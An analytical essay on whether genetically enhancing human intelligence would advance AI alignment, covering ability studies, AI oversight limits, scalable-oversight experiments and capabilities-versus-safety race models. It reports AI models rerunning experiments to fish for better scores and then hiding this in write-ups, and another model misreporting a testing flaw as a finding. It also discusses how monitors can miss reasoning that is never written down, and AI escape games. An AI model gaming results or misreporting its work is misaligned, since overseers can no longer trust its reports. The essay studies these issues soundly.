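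It is also unclear that greater intelligence brings this kind of judgement. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, MIRI says scientists cling to pet theories because humans generally aren't careful or self-aware enough, not because it's inevitable. It expects enhanced people to still make mistakes, but to stop being systematically overconfident in unfamiliar fields. Its main example is Einstein's discovery of general relativity. But Einstein also spent much of his last thirty years on an unsuccessful unified theory of physics, and Isaac Newton spent decades on alchemy. Their ability helped them make discoveries, but it didn't keep them from spending years on bad ideas. People with greater ability might be different, though the history of science gives little reason to assume so.

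### Ability and achievement within the top 1 per cent

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth offers better evidence that differences among very able people matter. It has followed more than 5,000 Americans who, as young adolescents, scored exceptionally well on the SAT, an exam designed for university applicants. The top 1 per cent starts at an IQ of about 135 and has no upper limit, so it covers a wide range of ability.

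*Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths* (Wai, Lubinski and Benbow, 2005) covers 1,975 people who scored in the top 1 per cent for mathematical reasoning before age 13. By age 33, the highest-scoring quarter had significantly more doctorates in mathematics and science, more patents and more tenured posts at the top 50 American universities than the lowest-scoring quarter.

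One possible explanation is that high scores help people get into good graduate programmes, and the training there leads to their later achievements. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) tested this in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* by comparing people with the same level of degree. They followed 1,586 people from the top 1 per cent for more than 25 years. At each level of degree (bachelor's, master's and doctorate), those with higher scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. The level of degree therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the higher scorers may still have gone to better universities.

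The study's ablest group scored in the top one in 10,000, equivalent to an IQ of roughly 156 or more. *Who rises to the top?* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) reports on 320 of them at the age of 38. By then 44 per cent had doctorates, 7.5 per cent had tenure at a research-intensive university and 15 per cent held a patent, compared with about 1 per cent of American adults. *When lightning strikes twice* (Makel and colleagues, 2016) found somewhat lower rates among 259 equally able people from a Duke University programme. By the age of 40, 37 per cent had doctorates, 4.3 per cent had tenure at such a university and 9 per cent held patents.

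These rates are impressive, but the gap between the top one in 10,000 and the rest of the top 1 per cent is less so. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) followed 1,650 people from the top 1 per cent for about four decades. They had produced 681 patents and 7,572 refereed articles, and 4.1 per cent had earned tenure at a major research university, compared with 4.3 per cent of the Duke group, whose members were a hundred times rarer. The top 1 per cent had about ten more years to earn tenure, which makes the gap look smaller, and the Duke figure represents only 11 people.

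Interests and training matter as well. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) compared 380 people whose childhood test scores put them in the top one in 10,000 with 586 students from leading American graduate programmes in mathematics, engineering and physical science. By their mid-thirties, the two groups were about equally likely to hold tenure-track posts at top-50 universities, but 26.6 per cent of the former graduate students held patents, compared with 14.5 per cent of the high scorers. Counting only the high scorers who had qualified through mathematics narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Fewer than half of the high scorers had become scientists, engineers or university teachers. Many had gone into medicine, law or business, and nearly everyone in either group who earned over $250,000 a year was a high scorer.

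Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, reviewed decades of research and found little consistent evidence of a point where more ability stops helping. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems*, another review, reaches the same conclusion and reports that differences in ability within the top 1 per cent matter in random samples as well as among children whose families entered them in a talent search.

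But ability leaves most creative achievement unexplained. Wai and Brown cite a pooled analysis of earlier studies in which ability and creative achievement had a correlation of only about 0.2, in science as in other fields, so ability accounted for about 4 per cent of the variance. Most of those studies relied on people's reports of their own achievements, and the analysis excluded samples of gifted people.

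Even a weak correlation makes some difference at the extremes. If the correlation is 0.2 and achievement follows a bell curve, raising an average person's ability by 45 points would raise their expected creative achievement by 0.6 SDs. Their chance of being in the top one in a thousand would rise about sevenfold, from 0.08 to 0.55 per cent.

The evidence therefore supports a modest version of MIRI's claim, that more capable people produce more science even near the top of the present range. It can't show that the trend continues above that range or would hold for genetically modified people. It also measures the wrong thing for the first-try argument. People can earn patents and tenure despite being wrong about many things, because colleagues and experiments will catch their errors.

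### How many people would each gain produce?

About 0.13 per cent of people have an IQ above 145. If embryo selection raised the average by 7 points, about the most that companies now promise from ten embryos, 145 would be (145 − 107) ÷ 15, or 2.53 SDs, above the new average, and about 0.56 per cent of people would exceed it. Among 10,000 selected births, that is about 56 people instead of 14.

The table repeats this calculation for larger gains and higher thresholds. It assumes that the children would otherwise average 100 and that the spread of their scores doesn't change. The last column applies the same bell curve to everyone now alive.

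| IQ above | Per 10,000 births, no enhancement | 7-point gain | 30-point gain | 45-point gain | People alive today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 14 | 56 | 1,590 | 5,000 | 11 million |
| 160 | 0.3 | 2 | 230 | 1,590 | 260,000 |
| 175 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 14 | 230 | 2,400 |
| 190 | 0.00001 | 0.0002 | 0.3 | 14 | 8 |

The 7-point gain quadruples the share of children above 145, but this adds only 42 such people per 10,000 selected births, and millions already exist. Increasing the world's total by even 1 per cent would take about 26 million selected births. Starting with abler parents helps somewhat. If their children would have averaged 115 without selection, 7 points would raise the number above 145 from about 230 to about 630 in every 10,000, which is still tiny compared with the number who already exist.

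If 10,000 children were born with a 45-point gain, about 5,000 would have IQs above 145, which would also hardly change the total number of such people. The gain would matter more at the extreme, because about 14 of the children would be above 190, more than the bell curve predicts for the whole world today. Nobody can measure an IQ of 190 reliably, and a bell curve may describe such extremes badly, but a 7-point gain would not have this effect under any plausible correction.

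MIRI's argument therefore needs strong enhancement, because it depends on people who are abler than anyone now available.

Small gains might still be valuable if nearly everyone had them. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a country's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the country does. It attributes this to the benefits of having intelligent neighbours and colleagues. The national correlation is weak evidence for that, because prosperity also pays for the schools and healthcare that raise test scores. If all of the roughly 130 million children born each year gained 7 IQ points, about 550,000 more of them would exceed 145, but almost everyone would have to conceive through IVF.

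### Why do so few very able people work on AI risk?

A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* argued against enhancement on the grounds that about 11 million people should already have an IQ above 145, yet almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. The commenter gave Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, as an example of someone who isn't. Ten years ago, these people might not have thought about AI, but the commenter held that this no longer excuses them. The commenter concluded that strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter and act accordingly, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. On this view, enhancement would do little about humanity's main weakness and might make things worse by creating new strategic problems.

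Benson-Tilsen disputed the figure because test designers set the average of 100 in rich, healthy countries. The commenter then tried other assumptions and got estimates between 1 million and 7.5 million, but the objection holds for all of them.

His main reply was that strategic competence is one of several rare abilities, like solving deep philosophical problems, understanding other people and organising large groups. He thinks each requires high intelligence together with other traits that nobody has identified. More intelligence would still greatly help people who have those traits. It can also partly make up for a lack of them, but only inefficiently and in people who have absorbed the right ideas. He had already argued in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that judgement and wisdom are difficult mental tasks, which more brainpower should make easier.

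This reply is plausible, but it greatly increases the number of enhanced people the plan needs. Suppose the missing traits occur in one person in a thousand and are unrelated to IQ. About 11,000 people alive today would then have those traits and an IQ above 145. If they aren't enough to solve alignment, the plan presumably needs people with the same traits and much higher intelligence. If enhancement raised IQ by 45 points, it would take about 740,000 births to produce one person with the traits and an IQ above 190. If the traits occurred in one person in ten, it would take about 7,400. Benson-Tilsen recognises the problem and wants to find out how parents and the surrounding culture could encourage the other traits.

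The objection has a weakness too, because people may stay out of AI safety for reasons other than poor strategy. They may have considered the arguments and judged the risk to be small, or thought they could contribute more elsewhere. Some have careers and families that make it hard to start again. Anyone who thinks AI is fairly safe will see their absence as good judgement. But the pattern is awkward for MIRI, which believes the danger is extreme and clear. If MIRI is right, millions of very able people have missed the danger, and intelligence within the present range has done little to help them see it.

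### Recruiting people who are already alive

If one in 10,000 of the 11 million people above 145 moved into alignment, the field would gain 1,100 researchers, or 100 with the commenter's lowest estimate. These recruits could start within months. The 10,000 selected births would supply 42 extra people above 145 after two decades, and most of them would choose other careers.

In the discussion under *New cause area*, Riccardo Zucco raised a similar objection to enhancement, saying it seemed more practical to work on alignment directly. Benson-Tilsen, who had done such work for about a decade, replied that adding resources "basically doesn't help at the moment". He said a significant part of the field agreed.

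His experience is relevant, but it comes mostly from MIRI's theoretical approach, and it doesn't show that a different group of very able people would also fail. When LessWrong users discussed bringing Tao into the field, some doubted that mathematical talent was what alignment lacked. One thought the important skill was using existing knowledge to build mental models that predict correctly in new areas, and suggested that forecasting political events might be a better test of it. Others worried that established mathematicians would be slow to change their views. The doubt about mathematical talent applies at least as strongly to embryos chosen for predicted IQ, since a recruiter can assess an adult's judgement from an interview and past work, but can't do this for an embryo.

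A campaign to recruit the world's most able people to alignment research could bring powerful AI closer. A contributor to the debate in *Relitigating the race to build friendly AI* thought there was a strong case that warning people about AI had already done so, although it had also helped to build the alignment field.

Hiring outstanding mathematicians and scientists to work on alignment would still test MIRI's theory much sooner than enhancement could. Paying 100 of them $500,000 a year for five years would cost $250 million, near the bottom of Benson-Tilsen's cost range for developing strong genetic enhancement. If they made real progress, the field would have less need for people more intelligent than anyone alive today. If they all became confident of different solutions, that would be good evidence that MIRI is right about human judgement, though not that a higher IQ would correct it.

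## Could enhanced people oversee AI systems more capable than themselves?

Enhanced people could probably judge harder AI systems' work than today's overseers can, but they would still read at roughly human speed, and they couldn't see reasoning that a system never writes down. If AI kept improving, it would soon outgrow any fixed gain in human ability. Enhanced overseers would be most useful for a few very difficult judgements, such as whether a proof about an AI system establishes what people need it to.

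### What overseers do

An overseer is a person who judges whether an AI system's work and behavior are acceptable. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, lists three tasks: auditing a model for worrying tendencies before its release, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. Overseers also grade a model's answers during training, which influences what it learns.

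Developers already leave much of the monitoring of AI systems to other AI models. A second model checks the first model's actions and often its "chain of thought", the text it writes while working through a problem. If the monitor detects something suspicious, it can block the action or alert a person. According to UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), monitors should catch honest mistakes as well as unauthorised actions.

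### Which limits could higher intelligence relax?

The most obvious problem for overseers is not understanding the AI's work, and higher intelligence should help with that, at least up to some level of difficulty. For example, a reviewer who can keep more of a large program in mind is more likely to notice that a harmless-looking change in one file disables a safety check in another.

Enhancement would help much less with the amount of AI work to be checked. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that up to nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. If each agent wrote only 1,000 words a day, reading everything would take about 17 million full-time readers, since someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words. A thousand enhanced people reading twice as fast would cover about one word in 8,000.

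Enhanced people could review a random sample of an AI system's actions instead of all of them, which would reveal common faults but not rare ones. If one action in a million is harmful, a reviewer who looks at 10,000 actions has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a harmful one. AI monitors can direct people to the most suspicious cases, but then the people depend on the monitors. An agent can also act too quickly for people to stop it, for example by deleting a database before anyone has read the command. If people have to approve every command first, the agent loses most of its advantage over a human worker.

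A high IQ also doesn't let anyone read reasoning that a model hasn't written down. If a model can plan a complicated task without a written chain of thought, its overseer sees only the actions, which may look innocent until the last one. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that several of the properties that allow monitors to catch misbehaviour are weakening in frontier models, some faster than UK AISI had expected. Enhanced scientists might invent better tools for examining a model's internal workings, but that would be a contribution to research, and ordinary overseers could use the tools too.

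### Experiments with weaker judges

"Scalable oversight" refers to methods that let a weaker judge supervise a stronger system. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works as the difference in ability grows. They had AI models of varying ability play four games in which one side tries to misbehave and the other tries to stop it.

They rated the players with the Elo system used in chess. If the deceiver's rating in a game is d points above the overseer's, the overseer's chance of winning is:

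1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

Equal players each win half the time. An overseer 200 points behind wins about 24 per cent of the time, one 400 behind wins 9 per cent, and one 800 behind wins 1 per cent.

Each model also had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers, so the team could see how much general ability improved a model's play in each role. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system whose general rating was 400 points above the first overseer's. They allowed for "nested" oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and used whatever number of steps worked best.

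| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap | Who benefits more from greater ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% | The overseers |
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue opposite sides | 51.7% | The judge |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a short program | 10.0% | The attacker |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% | The overseer |

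Debate looks best in the table, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, while a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins.

The last column is more encouraging for enhancement. In three of the games, extra capability helped the overseer, and it helped the deceiver less or not at all. The exception was code inspection, where extra capability helped models only a little as inspectors but a lot as attackers. Even there, the stronger attackers were better at writing flaws that worked, not at hiding them. The flaws were also simpler than real ones, and often obvious to humans.

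Engels and colleagues expect extra ability to stop helping once a player has mastered a game. Someone who plays noughts and crosses perfectly can at least draw against any opponent, however intelligent. In a simple counting game with a known winning strategy, the models' ratings levelled off in this way. So if developers can turn oversight into a task that people can do perfectly, overseers won't need to match the general ability of the system they oversee.

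### Do these results apply to people?

All the players in those games were AI models, and the deceivers were following instructions to deceive. A model that had learned to deceive people without being told to might behave differently. IQ points also can't be converted into Elo points, so nobody can tell whether a 45-point gain in IQ would add 50 Elo points or 500.

Debate, at least, seems to work similarly for human and AI judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about stories they hadn't read. Two AI models that had read the story argued for different answers. Human judges were right 60 per cent of the time without a debate and 88 per cent with one. AI judges improved from 48 to 76 per cent, the same 28-point gain.

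But those judges lacked information rather than ability. Anyone who saw the right passage could have understood it, and a debater could win by quoting it. A judge of alignment research might have every relevant document and still be unable to follow the argument. Debate could still help if the honest side can break its case into steps that the judge understands, and a more intelligent judge could handle larger steps. Debate would help much less if the main problem were a mistaken assumption shared by the debaters and the judge. Two advanced systems might also cooperate to mislead the judge, a possibility that the experiments by Engels and colleagues didn't cover.

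More capable AI judges did better on three of the four sets of questions the team tried, but on the fourth, a collection of yes-or-no questions, they did about as well as less capable ones. Enhancement would probably make people better judges of debates, but how much better would depend heavily on the subject.

### A fixed gain against a widening gap

Enhancement would raise a person's ability once. Parents could choose larger gains for the next generation, but those children would take another 20 years to grow up. AI companies release better models every few months.

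Suppose enhancement allowed people to judge tasks ten times as long as the ones they can judge now. The length of task that AI can complete is growing about tenfold a year, so the advantage would last about a year:

years gained = log(increase in what people can judge) ÷ log(yearly growth in what AI can do)

A hundredfold improvement in human judgement would last two years, and a thousandfold improvement would last three. If AI's task length only doubled each year, a tenfold improvement would last a little over three years. These figures are only illustrative, because long tasks aren't always hard to check. But any steady exponential growth in AI would overtake a fixed improvement in human judgement fairly quickly. Kinniment and colleagues report that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure, so the people who test AI are already having trouble keeping up.

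If governments halted AI development, the gap would stop widening and the human gain would keep its value. Engels and colleagues have a formula that shows how much this could matter. If oversight fails with probability p each time developers rely on it, and one failure means losing control for good, the time until the chance of still having control falls to one-half is:

time between attempts × log(½) ÷ log(1 − p)

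With an attempt every six months and a 10 per cent chance of failure each time, control has a half-life of about 3.3 years. If better overseers cut the chance of failure to 1 per cent and it stays there, the half-life rises to about 34 years. But in the experiments, oversight generally became less reliable as the overseen system got stronger, so the chance of failure would rise again if AI kept improving.

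Overseers can also use AI tools, which improve along with the systems they oversee. Most developers hope to keep up this way, and it works equally well for unenhanced people. It requires at least some of the tools to be trustworthy.

### Could AI systems do the alignment research?

If AI can oversee other AI systems, it might also be able to do alignment research. Nobody would then need to wait for enhanced children to do that research, unless MIRI is right that people couldn't check the AI's results.

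The problem begins in training. Developers can train a model to write working software by running its programs and rewarding the ones that pass tests. Training a model this way to align superhuman AI would require knowing which of its proposals work, but *Why would making humans smarter help?* points out that there is no "source of ground truth" for this. If developers instead rewarded the proposals that experts approved, the model might learn only to be convincing.

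More careful experts would help less than one might expect, because an AI system can make so many attempts. Suppose an expert wrongly accepts 1 per cent of unsound proposals. If a system submits 500 different ones, the chance that the expert accepts at least one is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

An enhanced expert who made a tenth as many mistakes would reduce this to 39 per cent, but it would return to 99 per cent if the system submitted 5,000 proposals. A sensible expert would become suspicious long before then, but a company that trains a model on experts' approval automates much the same search.

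AI systems already oversell their research. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, gave two leading models 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had described in a paper the models had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the better model achieved at most 15 per cent of the human method's improvement after adjusting for training time. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. One called this fishing for better results in its notes but mentioned the reruns only in passing in its final write-up, and the other didn't mention them.

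The reviewers caught this because they read the models' transcripts and knew what a real improvement would look like. Catching it would have been harder if the models had reasoned without writing anything down, or had worked on a problem that no human had solved. The reviewers' success supports checking AI research while people can still follow it, but doesn't answer MIRI's objection about later systems.

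Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's work. In October 2026 the two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements for an acceptable piece of work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which one of these two models tested other models but gave them too little room to finish their answers. As a result, 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer, and the model reported this as a key finding about the other models' abilities. The models generally did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement.

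Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by humans, which is a serious weakness in a system that might have to judge other AI systems' research.

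This is good evidence that AI can't yet replace alignment researchers, but weak evidence that it still won't be able to when enhanced children grow up. The best score rose from 65 to 82 per cent between the October and November reports. If AI improves at open-ended research as it has at other tasks, it could close the gap within a few years. The long-term case for enhanced researchers therefore depends on MIRI's claim that people couldn't recognise a correct answer even if AI produced one.

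### What machine-checked proofs leave for people

Mathematics is the clearest exception to that claim. In 2026 OpenAI's models produced a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory. OpenAI supplied the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The checking program only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones by permitted rules, so it doesn't need to understand physics or be as capable as the system that found the proof.

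After a computer had checked OpenAI's proof, a committee of five physicists and mathematicians still had a lot of work to do. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard question was whether the checked theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. The first version of the formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory was really Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. In an earlier statement, Douglas and colleagues described comparing the proof's definitions with those physicists and mathematicians normally use.

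The episode shows that people can verify a result without being able to find it, and perhaps without fully following the proof. The number of attempts matters much less than it did for ordinary proposals, because persuasive writing can't get an invalid step past the proof checker. But the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, and a system trained to produce theorems that people accept might learn to offer a weaker theorem that looks right. People therefore still have to read the theorem's statement and definitions carefully.

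### Can alignment claims be made checkable?

Engineers can prove some claims about software, such as that a program will never write outside the memory assigned to it, or that a gatekeeper will reject every command that isn't on an approved list. Proofs like these could make the software around an AI system much harder to break. But the claims that matter most for alignment are about the system's behaviour in the outside world, and there is no agreed way to write those as theorems.

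| Claim | What a computer could check | What people would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can't send data out of its container | Whether the container's code permits it | Whether the proof ignores some other route, such as a hardware fault or a helpful employee |
| A new training method makes the AI more honest | Whether it gave fewer false answers in a test | Whether the test covers the lies that matter, and whether the AI could tell it was a test |
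| A superhuman AI will reliably pursue what people value | A proof, if someone could write the theorem | Whether the theorem really describes what people value |

Suppose someone tries to prove that an AI system will never deceive its users. A rule against false statements wouldn't be enough, because true statements and well-chosen omissions can also mislead. The theorem could instead say that users will end up with accurate beliefs, but stating it would then require a mathematical description of how people form beliefs. A theorem that the system will do only what its overseers approve of is easier to write, but it is worthless if the system can mislead the overseers.

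The Yang–Mills committee could compare the formal theorem with definitions that specialists had refined over decades. Alignment has no such definitions, so a committee could easily approve a theorem that omits something important. Even with a perfect definition of honesty, proving that one of today's large neural networks meets it would be difficult, because the proof would have to cover billions of numerical settings that nobody designed individually. MIRI's objection therefore fails for claims that people can state precisely, but remains strong for the claim that a superhuman system is safe overall.

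Developers can still test much of the work in between. For instance, they can train a model to hide a fault and see whether a detection method invented by AI finds it. Passing this test is weaker evidence than a proof, since the method could still miss faults that arise naturally, but the result doesn't depend on how convincing the method's description sounds. Anyone who accepts the first-try argument will worry that such tests might stop working on the first dangerous system.

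Enhanced people would be more useful working on definitions than doing routine checking. A theorem's statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so reading speed matters little, and a handful of people who could see what a definition left out might contribute more than thousands of ordinary reviewers. They would need both mathematical ability and a good understanding of what people value, and embryo selection for IQ wouldn't provide that understanding.

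If enhanced people found a good definition, ordinary experts and computers could then do much of the checking. But an AI system might propose one first, perhaps decades before any enhanced child grew up. People would then have to decide for themselves whether that definition was right, because no computer could check it.

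## Would enhancement speed up dangerous AI more than safety?

Anyone able to see what a definition of honesty leaves out would probably also be good at inventing more powerful AI. Enhancement therefore lowers the risk only if it advances safety more than capabilities. Benson-Tilsen had always assumed that a more intelligent humanity would be safer. After he began working on enhancement, several people asked him whether it would just produce more talented people to build dangerous AI, so he wrote an essay on each side.

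### The reversal test

His shortest argument for enhancement relies on the reversal test, which Bostrom and Ord (2006) devised in *The Reversal Test* to expose an irrational preference for the status quo. Under this test, anyone who thinks that both raising and lowering intelligence would do harm should explain why humanity's current level is better than higher or lower levels nearby, since few points on a long scale are better than those on either side.

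Benson-Tilsen applies the test to AI in *HIA and X-risk part 1* and answers that a less intelligent humanity wouldn't be safer. This is less obvious than he suggests. If the average IQ fell by 30 points, only about one person in 3.5 million would score above 145, compared with one in 740 now, and AI research would probably slow drastically. People would also be worse at preventing wars and pandemics, but someone who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone might accept that. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), Yudkowsky similarly thought slower growth would probably be good news, because it would leave more time for safety research. (FAI, or "friendly AI", is an older name for aligned AI.) When a reader asked whether less intelligent politicians would help too, one reply accepted that they might, if all they did was slow growth or cut science funding,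 but warned that they could also make things worse in ways nobody had imagined.

Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that their test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a peak than a narrow one. The test therefore supports a gain of a few IQ points more strongly than the gain of 30 to 50 points that the alignment plan needs. The philosopher Steve Clarke argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016) that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that opponents of enhancement can meet its burden of proof in a way the two overlooked.

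Benson-Tilsen suggests one explanation opponents could give, which is that institutions have adapted to people as they are. For example, governments can partly control dangerous technologies, but this depends on officials understanding and keeping up with what researchers are doing. A rapid change in people's abilities could upset that arrangement, even if nothing else is special about the present level of intelligence.

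Bostrom and Ord considered a related objection about transition costs. They replied that these costs would occur only once, while the benefits would be permanent, and that schools already rewrite their curricula for much less important reasons. To remove any remaining bias, they imagined a chemical in the water supply that slightly damages everyone's brain, and a gene therapy that restores people to their former ability. Years later the chemical begins to disappear, which will leave people more intelligent than they were before it appeared. Nobody would want to put the chemical back, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that people should also welcome enhancement when no such chemical was ever involved.

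This is a good reply when society can recover from a difficult transition, but it is weaker for AI because a temporary loss of control over AI research could have permanent consequences. In the story, people's brains also recover gradually, which gives institutions time to adjust.

### The case against enhancement

Benson-Tilsen's other essay, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, lists every reason he could think of why enhancement might raise the risk. He doesn't believe all of them, but some make him hesitate.

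The most important reason to think enhancement would speed up dangerous AI more than safety is that capabilities research can make better use of extra talent. AI developers can try many ideas at once and quickly learn which ones work. A new training method often works with several kinds of network and many datasets, so one success gives researchers more experiments to try. Faster chips, better algorithms and discoveries about the brain can also advance capabilities. Alignment researchers have to understand why many types of solution fail before they know where to look, so adding people duplicates a lot of effort.

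Yudkowsky had made much the same argument in 2013. He thought careless developers could build dangerous AI by combining many separate pieces of work, whereas aligned AI would need a long series of insights, each building on the last. Faster economic growth would fund more research of both kinds, but the careless developers would gain more. He recognised that a richer world might develop enhancement sooner, but it would also reach dangerous AI sooner, so there might be less time for safety research both before and after enhancement arrived. This is a better argument against speeding up the whole economy than against enhancement, because a project devoted to enhancement needn't bring dangerous AI closer while the enhanced children are growing up.

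High salaries and prestige would also draw enhanced people towards capabilities research. AI companies can offer both, and Benson-Tilsen expects them to recruit enhanced people more effectively than anyone else. People have kept joining these companies despite years of public warnings, so enhanced children who grew up hearing the warnings might well join too. Benson-Tilsen also suspects that very able people are unusually attracted to ambitious technical puzzles that they can work on alone.

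The safety field is so small, however, that even a few recruits would make a difference. Suppose 100,000 people worked on capabilities and 3,000 on safety, and 1,000 enhanced people joined them. If 950 chose capabilities, that field would grow by about 1 per cent, while the other 50 would enlarge safety by 1.7 per cent. Capabilities would grow faster than safety only if fewer than about 3 per cent of the enhanced people chose safety. This calculation ignores how well each field uses its recruits, which is Benson-Tilsen's main worry.

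Benson-Tilsen expects enhancement to speed up regulation least of all. People who want to restrict AI already know how to explain the danger, but doing so takes a lot of work. Politicians then have to find time for the subject, accept an unpleasant idea and negotiate with one another. Greater intelligence wouldn't shorten this much, especially since most politicians and voters would be unenhanced. Political conflict over enhancement itself could also distract them from AI. Benson-Tilsen compares regulating AI research to preventing tax evasion or media piracy. Control might collapse once researchers became capable enough to evade the rules, rather than weaken gradually.

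He also suggests that AI developers might hurry because they fear that enhanced people would replace or stop them. This seems unlikely, because developers who expect superhuman AI within a few years have no reason to fear competition from children who haven't been born, and those who expect it to take fifty years are unlikely to plan that far ahead.

### Large training projects and new ideas

Benson-Tilsen calls capabilities research "Red" if it scales up and refines methods already known to work, and "Blue" if it looks for fundamentally new ones. He admits the division is rough, but enhancement would affect the two kinds differently.

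| | Red research | Blue research |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Training very large models | Developing new theories and algorithms |
| Resources | Data centres, large budgets and many staff | Ordinary computers and discussion |
| Regulation | Easier, because inspectors can find the data centres | Very hard, because it is difficult even to define |
| Likely role | Sets off rapid progress at any given time | Brings AGI closer in the long run |
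| Effect of enhancement | Mostly indirect, by attracting recruits and investment | Direct, because a shortage of difficult ideas holds it back |

He thinks speeding up Blue research would be especially bad because governments would find it very hard to stop. They might also struggle to stop Red research, since the companies doing it are rich and can lobby against new laws.

### A small model of the race

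Suppose capabilities researchers need 30 more years to build dangerous AI, and alignment researchers need 40 years to learn how to make it safe. If enhancement makes both groups work 50% faster, they finish in 20 and about 27 years, so dangerous AI still arrives before researchers know how to make it safe. If enhancement instead doubles the pace of alignment research but speeds up capabilities research by only 20%, alignment takes 20 years and capabilities 25, so the safety methods are ready first.

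In general, if enhancement multiplies the speed of alignment by a and the speed of capabilities by c, alignment finishes first when:

a ÷ c > 40 ÷ 30 ≈ 1.33

Alignment therefore has to speed up by at least a third more than capabilities. An equal speed-up never changes the order.

Suppose that governments could also prevent the danger by agreeing on an effective treaty, and that this takes 25 years however intelligent people are. Without enhancement, the treaty is ready five years before dangerous AI arrives. If enhancement makes both kinds of research 50% faster, dangerous AI arrives five years before the treaty.

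| What enhancement speeds up | Dangerous AI | Alignment | Treaty | Ready first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 years | 40 years | 25 years | Treaty |
| Everything by half, including diplomacy | 20 | 27 | 17 | Treaty |
| Both kinds of research by half | 20 | 27 | 25 | Dangerous AI |
| Alignment by 100%, capabilities by 20% | 25 | 20 | 25 | Alignment |

Enhancement can therefore make a safe world dangerous even if it helps alignment as much as capabilities, because it speeds up research without speeding up diplomacy.

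These figures assume that enhancement takes effect immediately, but enhanced children have to grow up first. If they start work in year 25, capabilities researchers have only 5 years of work left and alignment researchers still have 15. Alignment then has to speed up three times as much as capabilities to finish first.

| Year enhanced people start work | Capabilities work left | Alignment work left | How many times greater the alignment speed-up must be |
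|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 years | 40 years | 1.3 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| 25 | 5 | 15 | 3 |
| 29 | 1 | 11 | 11 |

The delay before enhanced people start work also limits the harm they could do. If they started in year 20, they would have to more than double the pace of capabilities research for dangerous AI to arrive before the treaty. If they started in year 25, the treaty would already be in force. Longer timelines would give them more influence over both outcomes. If 60 years of capabilities work and 80 years of alignment work remained at the outset, and enhanced people started in year 25, alignment work would then need to go only about 1.6 times as fast to be finished before dangerous AI arrived.

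Finishing alignment research first might not be enough. According to the Alignment Forum's entry on *differential intellectual progress*, friendly AI requires both a theory of safety and advances in capabilities, while dangerous AI may require only the second. If a safe method were ready in year 20 but added two years to development, a careless company might build superhuman AI in year 25 and a careful one in year 27. The careless company would finish first unless governments made everyone use the safe method. Enhanced researchers could therefore solve alignment and still depend on slow-moving regulators to get the solution adopted.

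### Does alignment gain more from exceptional ability?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered what would happen if people could speed everything up. If every process sped up equally, only the dates would change. Enhancement matters because it would speed up some processes more than others.

Bostrom distinguished dangers that accumulate over time from dangers that come with a particular transition. The longer countries keep nuclear weapons, for instance, the more likely they are to fight a nuclear war, so reaching a safer world sooner reduces that risk. The danger of creating superintelligence depends more on how well people have prepared for it. He compared this kind of risk to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

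If AI arrives sooner only because people are thinking faster, they may have done just as much thinking about safety by then, in fewer years. Bostrom expected them to have done more, because he thought alignment depends unusually heavily on exceptional intellectual ability. Capabilities researchers can make up for a lack of insight with time and experiments, but he saw little role for trial and error in making superintelligence safe. He also thought more capable people would be more likely to recognise the problem and prioritise it.

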